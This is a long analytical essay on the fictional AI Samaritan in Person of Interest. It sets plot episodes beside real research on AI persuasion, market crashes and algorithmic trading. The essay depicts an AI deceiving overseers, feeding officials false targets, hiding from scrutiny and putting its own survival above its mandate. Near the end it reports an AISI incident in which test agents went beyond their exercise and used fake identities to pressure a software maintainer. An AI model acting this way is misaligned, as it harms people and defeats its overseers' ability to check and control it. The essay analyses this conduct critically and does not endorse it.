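Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across more than 700 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same changes tended to make their claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and another group of colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the giver money, but it doesn't show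 that the giver's vote would change.

These experiments use people who have agreed to take part, but a campaign has to find voters and hold their attention. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) included that step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but that ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale. At those prices, persuading the 152,000 voters Perez needed would cost about $7 million to $11 million, if a campaign could get enough people to talk to a chatbot.

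Samaritan can reach people more easily than a campaign can. It controls the phone lines well enough to stop thousands of reminder calls, so it could have placed calls of its own. Lee's forecast would still have missed the margin by eight points, but he would have found no missing votes.

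## The day without crime, the crime wave and the attack on the stock market

Eight weeks after the rigged election, Samaritan turns its attention from politicians to the whole of New York in "The Cold War" (16 December 2014) and "If-Then-Else" (6 January 2015). It gives the city a day without crime, then a day of disorder, and then tries to crash the stock market. Hardly anyone knows who is responsible. The demonstration is meant for the Machine, which has been in hiding since Samaritan came online.

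The previous episode suggests why Samaritan suddenly wants to talk to the Machine, though the Doux Reviews critic found this random. In that episode, Greer and Rousseau work out that Samaritan has a blind spot and that the Machine somehow caused it. If Samaritan cannot find Finch's team through surveillance, it has to give them a reason to come out of hiding.

### The death of Rachel Farrow's husband

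The Machine gives Reese the number of Rachel Farrow, who intends to kill her abusive husband, a hedge fund manager. When Reese arrives, Lambert is already reassuring her that she need not, because her husband has died of an "accidental" insulin overdose, as Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* recounts. Lambert, who poisoned him, then tells the Machine through a camera that Samaritan says hello.

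Reese had faced a similar case in the first season and sent the abuser to a Mexican prison, although an abusive husband had killed the woman Reese loved. Samaritan's solution spares Rachel a murder conviction, but it doesn't save a life. If she had killed her husband, the police would have recorded a murder. Because Lambert killed him with insulin, they will presumably record an accident, and the city's murder count will be one lower.

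### The offer and the threat

Across the city, Samaritan then reaches people in danger before Finch's team can, leads the police to criminals who had long evaded them, and keeps the trains running at their best. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, it also prevents crimes by executing guilty people without trial.

The day with almost no crime is convincing evidence of Samaritan's power because it could not be luck. Police in the real New York recorded about 290 major felonies a day in 2014. A day without murder would prove little. The city recorded about 330 murders that year, so if they fell at random, about two days in five would have had none, and in February 2015 it went twelve days without one.

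The day without crime is much weaker evidence that Samaritan's rule would be good. The blogger Mark, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’*, objected that the perfect day exists only because Samaritan intervened in thousands of ways, so it cannot justify Samaritan. He also pointed out that Samaritan disguises its executions. This affects the result as well as the ethics, because the victims of disguised killings don't appear in the crime figures. A single day also doesn't show what Samaritan would do after it had won. And Samaritan's side chose the test, as it did in Greer's 24-hour trial for Senator Garrison.

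Shaw, a member of Finch's team who used to kill people on the Machine's information, is still tempted by the offer. She is less sure than the others that a benevolent AI ruler is impossible. Finch answers that peace is not worth letting a single non-human judge sentence everybody.

Lambert tells Root that Samaritan wants a meeting, but the Machine doesn't agree to one. The next day Samaritan reverses course. It obstructs the team's rescues, causes traffic jams and releases a mass of private information, including lists of people in witness protection. According to Mark, seven of those in witness protection die. Fusco and his colleagues run from one crime to the next.

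Samaritan merely stops preventing some of this crime, but it is responsible for the leaks. The A.V. Club's critic thought the leaks demonstrated people's capacity for evil, and Greer says that mankind "requires oversight, not coddling". Yet the people who killed the witnesses could do so only because Samaritan told them where to look. Without Samaritan, New York would be as it was the week before, with its usual 290 felonies a day. Samaritan instead compares its best day with a day it has sabotaged, so, like a protection racket, it offers protection partly from harm it causes.

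The threat leads to a meeting between the two systems. In a church, Root holds a gun on Lambert, Rousseau puts one to Root's head, and Reese aims at Rousseau from the rafters. Nobody fires, and Root leaves with the address of a school in New Rochelle. There she speaks for the Machine, and the boy Gabriel speaks for Samaritan. Neither system yields, and Samaritan asks whether the Machine would give its life to save its human agents. That evening Greer watches as Samaritan enters the systems of the New York Stock Exchange.

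### How the team stops the crash

When "If-Then-Else" begins, share prices are rising and falling sharply. Root explains that Samaritan is causing the rebounds to keep the exchange's automatic failsafes from tripping, according to TVRage's *If-Then-Else*. The Machine has had a hacker write software to counter the attack, but somebody has to install it inside the building.

Finch and Root get in by posing as camera technicians, and Reese and Fusco join them. They head for the basement servers, which Finch says process 90% of the trades. A hand scanner protects the server room, so Shaw follows a man who has a bypass code onto the subway. There a passenger named Gary, who has lost all his money, reveals a bomb strapped to his body.

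In the basement the lights go out, the lift locks and Samaritan's gunmen open fire. The team shelters in a break room while the Machine simulates hundreds of thousands of plans in a few seconds. Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* describes the failed plans that viewers see, in which Shaw shoots Gary and never gets the code, several of the team die, and the market crash causes another great depression. The Machine chooses a plan that gives the team about a 2% chance of survival.

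This time Shaw talks Gary out of it and gets the code. Finch installs the software and the market steadies. When they try to leave, the lift will not move, and the override button is across the room, in the gunmen's line of fire. Shaw pushes Root into the lift and runs for the button. Rousseau shoots her, and Greer's people take her prisoner.

### What the crash was for

Critics disagreed about Samaritan's purpose. Showbiz Junkies saw the crash as a trap, the latest attempt to lure the Machine out of hiding, and the evidence for this is strong. Greer tells Lambert to expect Finch's team and promises them a rude awakening. The building is a good place for an ambush because its cameras are on a closed system that the Machine cannot see until Finch and Root connect it. Samaritan had also just asked whether the Machine would die for its agents, and now it has them at gunpoint.

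Samaritan calls itself a god at the school, so another interpretation is that it meant to reveal itself to the world as one. But it makes no announcement during the crash and claims no credit, and nobody in the trading room or on the subway has heard of it. A week later, Gabriel goes to the White House and demands to see the President, so Samaritan may be ready to reveal itself to one powerful man.

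The A.V. Club's critic thought that economic ruin could give Greer the world without borders he has wanted since 1973, when he was a spy and discovered that his chief was working for the Soviet Union. Greer speaks of a new world order, and TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* likewise describes a plan to hurt far more than "this small city". The threat was evidently real, since the Machine expected a depression if the attack continued.

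The trap is the best supported of these explanations, and it is compatible with the economic one. Samaritan could kill the team if they came and have its new order if they stayed away. The rebounds it engineered suit both aims, because they prevented a halt in trading that would have ended the emergency before Finch arrived.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A real crash on May 6, 2010 shows how plausible the attack is. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Worries about European debt had unsettled the markets before the crash, and buyers were scarce.

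1. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company's program aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, took many of the contracts at first. At about 2:41 they began to sell them on, and the price fell by 3% in the next few minutes.
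3. With few other buyers left, these traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The rising volume made the fund company's program sell faster.
4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover.
5. The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading, and some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to use. A few shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. By 3:00 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels.

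The main indices, already down more than 4% on the day, lost another 5% to 6% within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Samaritan's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A badly designed selling program in a market short of buyers | A virus in the exchange's systems |
| Size | A further 5% to 6% off the indices | Enough for a depression, in the Machine's simulations |
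| What ended it | A five-second pause, after which buyers returned | Software that Finch installs by hand |
| Recovery | Most prices within about 15 minutes | Prices steady soon after the installation |

The real event suggests that the start of Samaritan's attack would be easy, since one company did it by accident, without breaking into anything. A depression is much harder to cause, because people who think a share is worth $40 will buy it at $30, and prices recover unless something has changed their minds. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and no depression followed. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Share prices dropped sharply but recovered within minutes, once people learned that the report was false.

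Samaritan already had a better way to attack the market, which was to leak secrets as it had the day before. If it published true and damaging secrets about the accounts of large banks, there would be no reason for prices to recover.

The setting is less realistic. By 2015 the New York Stock Exchange ran its trading from a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, and most US share trading took place outside the exchange. In July 2015 a software fault stopped the exchange for more than three and a half hours, and trading continued on other exchanges.

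### What trading halts would do to the attack

After 2010, regulators and exchanges strengthened the automatic halts that Root calls failsafes. The rules in force when the episode aired worked on two levels:

- **The whole market.** If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops everywhere for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%. From 3:25 p.m. these two halts no longer apply, but a fall of 20% closes the market for the day at any time.
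- **Single shares.** Each share has a price band around its average over the previous five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies. If trading stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, that share pauses for five minutes.

Samaritan's rebounds could get around both the price bands on individual shares and the market-wide limit. A share that falls by about 1% a minute stays inside its band, because the band moves down with it. The market-wide limit resets at each day's close, so Samaritan could take 6.9% off the index every day without a halt, and the index would lose 30% in five days.

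Spreading the crash over five days to avoid the automatic halts would work only if nobody intervened in that time. Losses that stopped just short of the limit each day would look like manipulation to any analyst, and officials can close the markets without waiting for an automatic trigger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York exchanges stayed shut until 17 September. Exchanges could also cancel the trades, as they did in 2010.

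Samaritan's timing is also odd. The Person of Interest Wiki puts the rescue between 3:08 and 3:16 p.m., based on a surveillance clock on screen. If Samaritan had waited until 3:25 to make its main push, it would have faced only the 20% limit, though for just 35 minutes.

### Trading programs that learn

Recent research describes how trading programs can harm a market without anyone attacking it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated a market where several traders know something about an asset's true value. Each trader is a reinforcement-learning program that tries different order sizes and learns from its profits. Although the programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would and made larger profits than competition allows.

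The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When few random trades disturbed the price, they could tell from an unusual price that one of them had traded aggressively. All of them then traded aggressively for a while, which punished the one that had started. When random trades were common, the programs couldn't detect this from the price. Those that lost money on an aggressive order through bad luck stopped placing such orders, so they all ended up trading cautiously. In both cases prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew, and the market became less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further.

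The programs were simple and the market was a model, so the results don't show that real trading firms' systems collude. They still raise a problem for regulators, who usually look for messages or agreements between traders. A market with less liquidity would also be easier to crash, although these programs profited by holding back, the opposite of what Samaritan does.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models trade through a simulated order book in roles such as value investor, momentum trader (who buys what is rising) and market maker. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. If many firms gave similar instructions to the same few models, the models' orders could bunch together, much as the high-frequency traders' orders did in 2010.

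The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee came closest to describing Samaritan's attack in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It warned that an autonomous trading model might learn that market stress raises its profits and act to make stress more likely. There was no known case of this happening. The scenario is more plausible than the episode in one respect, because the model would need only a profit target and permission to trade.

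### Why a hidden system acts so visibly

A reader of Doux Reviews suggested that the Machine could simply expose Samaritan, which, like a vampire, has good reason to avoid human attention. This is a serious objection to the plot, because after eight months in the background Samaritan now disrupts a city of eight million people and the world's best-known stock exchange.

Samaritan risks less than it seems to, because people can see an event without knowing who caused it. New Yorkers notice a quiet day, a flood of leaks and a falling market, but each has a familiar explanation. Hackers had stolen and published Sony Pictures' files weeks before the broadcast, so viewers would easily have believed a hacker was responsible. Even with the trading records, SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their account of a 2010 crash that lasted minutes. US prosecutors took almost five years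 to charge Navinder Sarao, a west London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash.

The Machine also has no safe way to tell anyone. Its evidence would reveal its own existence and lead Samaritan to Finch. Officials would have to act on that evidence, and they get their intelligence from Samaritan.

The crime wave and the stock market crash fit a quiet takeover less well than the election does. The election fraud worked only as long as Dawson's victory looked ordinary. The crime wave and the crash were sudden, and they worked by hurting people where the Machine could see it. They were quiet only in that the public didn't know whom to blame. Samaritan used these attacks because it had a rival that cared about the victims. Without the Machine, it would have had no one to threaten and could have gone on filling public offices.

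Hacking could explain a falling share price, but not the evidence left by the gunfight in the basement. In the next episode, Samaritan refuses Control's request to see a suspected terrorist's laptop, and Reese and Root kidnap her to ask what happened to Shaw. She doesn't know, but once she is free she goes to the stock exchange to look for herself.

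## How Samaritan works through companies, recruits and misled officials

TV Tropes' *Control-Alt-Delete* describes how Control finds the basement of the stock exchange spotless. A guard denies that anyone has cleaned it, but fresh paint comes off when Control runs a finger along the wall. Samaritan cannot do physical work itself, so it depends on people for jobs like this, and many of them have no idea that it exists.

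### The puzzle game

In "Nautilus" (30 September 2014), the Machine gives Reese the number of Claire Mahoney, a college student who once beat three chess computers at once. Her parents have since died in a road accident, and her student adviser fears that she will kill herself. She finds instructions hidden in the picture of a cryptic post on an obscure message board. She follows them into the network of Silverpool, a private military company, and steals evidence of a cover-up.

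Claire follows a trail of clues across Manhattan with Silverpool's gunmen after her. One clue is in Braille, and another is a nautilus shell on a row of park banners that lines up only from one spot. Finch meets her on the roof of 30 Rockefeller Plaza. He warns her that the game's maker will try to recruit her and urges her to find her own discipline instead of accepting someone else's. She goes on to the last site, where somebody has cut the wires of the switch she came for. Silverpool's men close in, an unseen sniper kills them, and a hidden phone delivers a message that Person of Interest Wiki quotes as "I will protect you now." Samaritan then labels her an asset.

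The game runs every 27 days in a different city, and Claire was the third person to take the puzzle, according to SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* review. The game is modeled on Cicada 3301, a series of real online puzzles that began in January 2012 and whose purpose is still unknown.

The critic at Doux Reviews (2014) could not see why Claire gave the post more than a glance, or why she hacked a mercenary company because a picture told her to. The A.V. Club's partial explanation is that a past suicide attempt shows how little her life meant to her. Samaritan also doesn't need any particular person to respond, because it can leave the post where thousands will see it and wait for the few who keep going. Anyone who reaches the last roof has solved codes, broken the law and carried on under threat of death.

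Samaritan also uses the game's players before it recruits them. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it used Claire to stop another surveillance system from emerging, and it blocked AI research to prevent competition. Claire had not yet heard of Samaritan when she helped it.

Claire Mahoney returns in "Q&A" (17 February 2015) with a bullet wound in the shoulder, claiming to be on the run. She offers Finch a hard drive that she says contains Samaritan's source code. He suspects that plugging it in would expose everyone close to him, and she gives herself away by calling him Harold, a name he never told her. She then takes him at gunpoint to a charter school and shows him Samaritan's work on education and on food and water shortages, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney*. Finch replies that Samaritan was willing to shoot her to get what it wanted, and asks how far it would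 go to make the schoolchildren believe in it. After Root rescues him, Claire tells Greer that the sniper was supposed to miss, and he replies that if she had died, it would have been for a good cause.

### Investors and tablets

In "Pretenders" (28 October 2014), Finch travels to Hong Kong and befriends Beth Bridges, who owns a small technology company. He pays a thief to steal her laptop so that he can plant malware on it. Bridges later telephones a possible investor, who is a Samaritan operative. The operative reports to Greer that Samaritan is buying shares in companies around the world. It is also founding technology firms on every continent and looking for new algorithms to improve itself.

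This wouldn't strike Bridges as odd, because founders often look for investors and seldom learn where all of an investor's money comes from. Samaritan can gain influence over what she builds without threatening her or lying about much.

Two weeks later, in "Honor Among Thieves", Samaritan takes an interest in a project to distribute tablet computers, which would let it watch and influence more Americans. Control is the official who is supposed to oversee Samaritan. By January, according to TV Tropes, her daughter Julia is using one of the tablets, which puts Samaritan's software in their home.

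In the same episode, Samaritan alerts the US government to smuggled vials of Marburg virus, a deadly relative of Ebola, so that agents will find and destroy them. An official who checked the warning would have found it true, but Samaritan then redirects the operation and takes the vials for its own use.

### The ruin of Sulaiman Khan

In "Search and Destroy" (7 April 2015), Khan is chief executive of Castellum, whose antivirus software runs on most networked devices. A hacker publishes his private emails, evidence of his wife's affair and documents that make him look like an embezzler. The board votes unanimously to dismiss him.

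Khan has noticed that Castellum draws more power than its servers should need and has bought large amounts of diesel despite not using a generator. He steals a friend's pass to read the electricity meters, and the police arrest him. At the Rikers Island jail, a guard finds felony charges on his record that weren't there before, and Samaritan pays an inmate $50,000 to kill him, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Search and Destroy*. Reese breaks him out. The trail leads to an underground site in a forest, where Samaritan is using a modified version of Khan's software to search the world's devices for the Machine's code.

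Decima's agents capture Khan soon afterwards. Greer tells him that the search failed because the Machine isn't on any network they could find. Khan asks to look Samaritan in the eyes, and Greer shoots him and leaves him to die in front of its screen.

Zoe Morgan, a fixer who helps Reese, points out that the leak omits a 2008 accounting scandal at Castellum. She concludes that the hacker has a personal grudge against Khan. A better explanation, given Samaritan's purpose, is that it needed the company to keep its customers, because each one who removed the software would have left it one fewer device to search. It therefore ruined only Khan, who was asking about the electricity. Samaritan could forge his criminal record, but its computers needed power, and the meters recorded how much they used.

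### Control asks for the reasons

Since Samaritan replaced Northern Lights, Control has received names through an office called Research, and her operatives have killed the people named. In "Control-Alt-Delete" (13 January 2015), she tells the President's chief of staff, Mike Richelli, that Research has "handled" 853 threats, and makes clear that she means killed.

That day Samaritan identifies four men in Detroit as a terrorist cell. Control wants to be certain before her team attacks and keeps asking questions, but Travers, Samaritan's representative in the Pentagon, tells her to trust the system. The team kills three of the men and finds parts for backpack bombs. The fourth, Yasin Said, jumps through a window and escapes.

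Eight months after Senator Garrison promised her an open system, Control asks to see what is on Travers's computer, and he refuses. When she insists, he shuts down Research with a phone call, and no more names arrive. Garrison tries to intervene, but Greer phones to say that Travers is "my eyes and ears inside your organisation". He compares Samaritan to a marvellous car and adds, "Surely you didn't think I'd let you drive it yourselves?", a line quoted in SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* review. Travers gives way only after Control accepts Samaritan's terms, according to Person of Interest Wiki.

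During the 24-hour trial, government officials could disable Samaritan by withholding the feeds. Now they rely on Samaritan for warnings, and Greer can withhold those. The threat works because many of the warnings are presumably real.

Control keeps investigating in secret. She sends the operative Devon Grice because he once disobeyed orders by letting Shaw escape, which suggests that he isn't working for Samaritan. He gets Said's laptop, but it overheats and catches fire. Samaritan orders Control to stop, and Travers reassigns her operatives. When she tries a satellite phone in a park, a cyclist leaves a microphone nearby. She finally goes after Said herself, but Reese and Root stop her car with a rocket launcher and question her about Shaw. Finch tells her that she isn't in control of anything and calls her "the janitor".

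Once free, Control finds Said in a cabin outside Toronto. He tells her that he and his three friends won the Nautilus game and then wrote code for an employer they knew nothing about. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Cast and Characters*, Samaritan had hired them while posing as a multinational company. When they finished the job, it presented them as terrorists so that Control's operatives would kill them. Said asks Control whether she has considered that Decima may be lying to her. She says no and shoots him.

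Viewers disagree about why she killed Said. SpoilerTV's reviewer thinks she still believed Samaritan's warning, while TV Tropes contributors think she knew he was innocent and killed him to hide her doubts. If they are right, she did it so that she could still find out whether she was killing innocent people. Her visit to the stock exchange afterwards shows that she had doubts, but not how strong they were when she shot him.

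### Why the names looked right

Control has almost no way to discover a mistake, because no attack follows whether her operatives kill a terrorist or a programmer. The evidence doesn't help her either, since Samaritan can have bomb parts planted in a programmer's flat.

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Samaritan adds its own enemies to the list. She should become more suspicious only when she sees something more likely if Samaritan is cheating than if it is honest. A convincing case file is about equally likely either way, so after 853 of them her suspicion should still be 10%. The refusal to open the computer should make her more suspicious, because an honest system might refuse in order to protect a source, but a dishonest one has a stronger motive. If a dishonest system is four times as likely to refuse, her suspicion should rise to about 31%, and the burning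 laptop should raise it further.

Random checks work well on ballots but would work poorly here. Samaritan had to alter about 4% of the votes to change the result in New York, but it needed only four false names to get rid of the programmers. If they were the only innocent people among 857 victims, an investigator who reopened 50 cases at random would have about a 21% chance of picking at least one of them. A 95% chance would require reopening about 450 cases. Each review would also need evidence that Samaritan hadn't supplied.

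A second source would have helped Control a great deal. When Said boards a train to Canada, viewers briefly see him as the Machine does, with the white marking it gives to people who are no threat to national security, but Control has no access to that judgment.

SpoilerTV's reviewer wondered how Samaritan was any better for the government than Northern Lights, which had never caused it such trouble. Under Northern Lights, somebody had to investigate each number, which gave them a chance to notice an error. Samaritan removes that chance by supplying the evidence along with the name. Northern Lights was still open to abuse. Control herself had used it to have people killed for knowing about the Machine, and the operatives who carried out her orders had as little chance of spotting the deception as she has now.

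### Who knows, and who would rather not

Greer's deputy Lambert (Asset 401) knows he serves Samaritan, as do Travers and, by "Q&A", Claire. Any of them could betray Samaritan, a risk it avoided by choosing Dawson as governor. Said and his friends thought they were working for an ordinary company, so they could not have revealed much and had no warning when Samaritan decided to get rid of them.

Garrison belongs to neither group. He knows that Samaritan exists and has the authority to ask about it, but asking is dangerous. In "Panopticon" (23 September 2014), he complains to Greer that Decima has shut down as a company and that he no longer knows where the government's data is. Greer considers killing him, but Samaritan tells Greer not to do it yet. In January, Garrison asks for Said's computer on Control's behalf, but Greer threatens to cut off contact with Samaritan.

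Richelli learns about Samaritan from the boy Gabriel, who correctly predicts the market's closing figure and the loss in Richelli's portfolio. Samaritan can move the market, so the prediction shows its power more than its foresight. Gabriel then demands a meeting with the President, and Richelli understands that refusing could bankrupt him.

Fusco, who is on Finch's side, also avoids knowing about the Machine and Samaritan by ignoring Finch's explanations. His ignorance does little harm because he has no authority over either system, whereas Garrison's ignorance leaves nobody in Congress to question Samaritan.

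In "Asylum" (28 April 2015), Control decides to find out the truth about Samaritan and kidnaps Shelly Spencer, who runs its moles inside her agency. The A.V. Club's review singles out the scene in which Control holds up one photograph after another while Shelly makes excuses. Samaritan has coached Shelly to appeal to Control as a mother, because it knows that Control lost her own mother when she was young. Control now distrusts Samaritan but can no longer trust her own staff to act on her suspicions. A week later, in the season finale, Samaritan's agents seize her.

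### Test agents and a software maintainer

Real AI systems have also tried to get people's help by deceiving them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of them, AI agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

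The gravest of these actions was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

AISI's choices contributed to the behaviour. It had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of its instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. AISI does not know to what extent the agents understood that the people were real.

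These agents were very different from Samaritan. They were trying to finish a task that people had set them, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, whereas Samaritan runs for nineteen months. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. This is the closest parallel to Samaritan's recruiting, though the recruits were other AI agents.

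The maintainer was also in a much stronger position than Control. The fake identities could make the change look popular, but the maintainer could still read the code and reject the change without losing anything. Control could not see what was on Said's computer, and when she insisted, Travers cut off her warnings about real terrorists.

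## The classification and killing of "deviants"

Yasin Said and his three friends die because Samaritan lies that they are terrorists. It describes many of its later victims accurately. They depart from its norms or get in its way, and it treats either as grounds for killing them.

### The four labels

Samaritan labels everyone who is not a threat, deviant or asset *irrelevant*. Officials at Northern Lights used that word for ordinary murders, but Samaritan uses it for people with no bearing on its plans. These people are the safest. To protect Ethan Garvin, a police analyst who has stumbled on one of Samaritan's murders, Root and Finch publish the secret he was chasing, so that killing him would no longer achieve anything.

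*Deviant* is the loosest label. Person of Interest Wiki lists four early examples, all classed as threats to national security. The police arrest one, Umarov, during the 24-hour trial, while Samaritan only tracks another, Alan B. Henderson. Lambert and the police shoot the other two, Stephen E. Soto and a man called Jefferson, who belong to Vigilance. From the start, then, the label covers terrorist suspects as well as social misfits, and it can lead to anything from surveillance to death. Samaritan also detects when people depart from their own routines, which is how it catches Root impersonating somebody it is watching.

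### How two mandates lead to killing misfits

Samaritan's two mandates, the Dominant one on national security and the Auxiliary one on its own survival, don't mention social norms. The series doesn't show how Samaritan gets from the mandates to killing people for deviance, but they leave room for this reasoning:

1. A threat is somebody who may do harm in future, so Samaritan doesn't need a crime or proof of one.
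2. Samaritan interprets the mandates itself, so it decides who may do harm.
3. Samaritan protects the country, so anyone who endangers Samaritan also endangers the country. The two mandates become one.
4. People who behave unpredictably are harder to protect and harder to control. Unusual behaviour therefore begins to look like a threat.

An arrest would also remove a threat, but the mandates do not limit the means. By the fifth season, Samaritan is using another label, "potential obstructionist", for Fusco, a detective who has broken no norm and is looking for missing people as part of his job.

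### Vigilance and the journalist

PopOptiq's *Person of Interest, Season 4, Episode 1* describes the destruction of Vigilance as Samaritan's first action. Lambert shoots one member inside the 8th Precinct police station, where officers could have locked the man up instead. Vigilance's members were violent, and they were also witnesses who could deny planting the courthouse bomb. Killing them therefore served both mandates, and the episode gives no way to tell which one Samaritan was following.

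The fourth season opens with a clearer case. In Budapest, Martine Rousseau kills a journalist who may have found out about Samaritan. Nothing suggests that the journalist was a danger to the United States, so only the survival mandate explains the murder.

### The Correction

In "Asylum" (28 April 2015), Control tortures Shelly Spencer, who works for Samaritan, until Shelly admits that something called the Correction will happen on 6 May. Control then kills her. In "YHWH", a week later, Control tries to stop what she takes to be a terrorist attack. Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 422* describes her investigation scene by scene.

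Control's colleague Schiffmann knows of only one lead, a house in Washington's Columbia Heights district that a memo has put off limits to all intelligence agents. When Control asks who issued the memo, Schiffmann says that Control did, but Samaritan had forged it. Control and Devon Grice break into the house and find signs of bomb-making, with some of the materials already gone. She asks Senator Garrison to cut off Samaritan's feeds and go back to the Machine, but he tells her to get a grip. During their meeting she copies his phone, then uses the copy to lure Greer into a room where she is waiting with a gun.

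Control concludes that the target is the Supreme Court, which is due to hear a case on government surveillance the next day. She sends Grice to evacuate the building, but he finds no bomb. Greer laughs at her and says Samaritan would never have planned such an attack, because it would have drawn attention to Samaritan. Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* quotes his explanation: "Kill a few people at random, nothing changes. But kill the right people..." Control then reads on the monitor that the plot was a test. Greer thanks her for identifying the agents who would have caused trouble, and two of his men put a bag over her head and take her away. The series never shows what becomes of her.

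Samaritan has learned whom Control trusts from her warnings to them. Grice dies by gunshot and Schiffmann by lethal injection. In New York, a sniper kills the gang leader Dominic Besson and badly wounds his rival, Carl Elias, but spares Fusco, who is standing beside them. Samaritan answers "NOT YET" when Greer asks whether the Correction is finished.

Control could have passed the test only by ignoring evidence of a bomb in the capital. Garrison passed because he refused to believe her. Control failed because she tried to stop an attack on the United States, as the Dominant Mandate requires, and Samaritan removed her under the Auxiliary Mandate. When the two mandates conflict, Samaritan puts its own survival ahead of national security, although their names imply the opposite order.

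Greer calls killing a hundred or so people an empty act, but he never says how many the Correction kills. Viewers see three deaths, one wounding and one abduction. The A.V. Club's review of *Person of Interest* complains that the criteria remain a mystery, and suggests that Dominic and Elias became targets because of their infatuation with power. Samaritan could also have targeted them because they were gangsters, or because they both knew about Finch's team, which it was trying to destroy that same day.

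### The tunnel of bodies

The killing continues through the final season. In "ShotSeeker" (17 May 2016), Garvin works with a system that uses microphones to detect gunshots. Krupa Naik reported a shooting at her flat, which the system dismissed as a false alarm, but Garvin finds that the shots were real and that Naik has disappeared. Samaritan tampers with the system so that it reports Garvin firing a gun, in an attempt to get the police to kill him.

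Naik had been working for a non-profit on a way to turn fresh produce into powder. The episode doesn't explain why such research would be a reason to kill her. Perhaps a cheap supply of food would have upset Samaritan's plans for farming or population, but this is a guess.

Six days later, in "A More Perfect Union", Fusco follows the trail of missing people to a demolition site in Queens. In a tunnel he finds the bodies of Naik; Howard Carpenter, a city planner; and Bruce Moran, Elias's oldest friend. The demolition begins while he is inside, and he is lucky to survive. According to TVmaze's *exe Recap*, the police later recover a dozen bodies and the newspapers blame a serial killer. Martin LeRoux, a federal agent, kidnaps Fusco and admits to the murders, which he says were necessary. He plans to pass Fusco off as the serial killer's next victim.

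It is less clear whether another killing really happened. In "QSO", Lambert takes Shaw out of captivity and tells her to shoot a woman. Samaritan has put Shaw through thousands of simulations to make her betray her friends, so she assumes this is another one and shoots. Lambert then tells her it was real, and she believes him. But when she escapes in the next episode, he falsely tells her that the escape is a simulation.

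### The virus and everyone's DNA

The title of "Reassortment" (24 May 2016) refers to the way influenza viruses swap genes. A flu virus carries its genes in eight pieces, so when two strains infect the same cell, the new viruses can contain a mixture of both. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics began with human viruses that had picked up genes from bird flu viruses. In the episode, Samaritan combines H5N1 bird flu with a human strain and makes a man named James Ko the carrier. Ko dies in a New York hospital, which Samaritan then seals with Reese and Finch inside. Samaritan's recruit Jeffrey Blackwell injects a nurse and Fusco with the virus and tries to infect a doctor. Root finds a cure in time to save all three.

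The epidemic seems to have been meant to do more than kill three people. At the end, Blackwell's handler, Mona, calls the operation a success because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) will now require everyone to be vaccinated, which will give Samaritan the population's DNA.

Samaritan's purpose for the DNA is less certain. Person of Interest Wiki says that Mona mentioned it only vaguely and that it remains unknown. Some summaries of the season say that Samaritan will use the samples to decide who may live, but the wiki's account is safer.

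The scheme also has practical weaknesses. In the United States, the power to require vaccination lies mainly with the states, and the CDC normally only makes recommendations. An injection doesn't collect DNA, so someone would have to take a sample separately. Samaritan would not need everyone's sample just to identify people. *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) estimated that a database of 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

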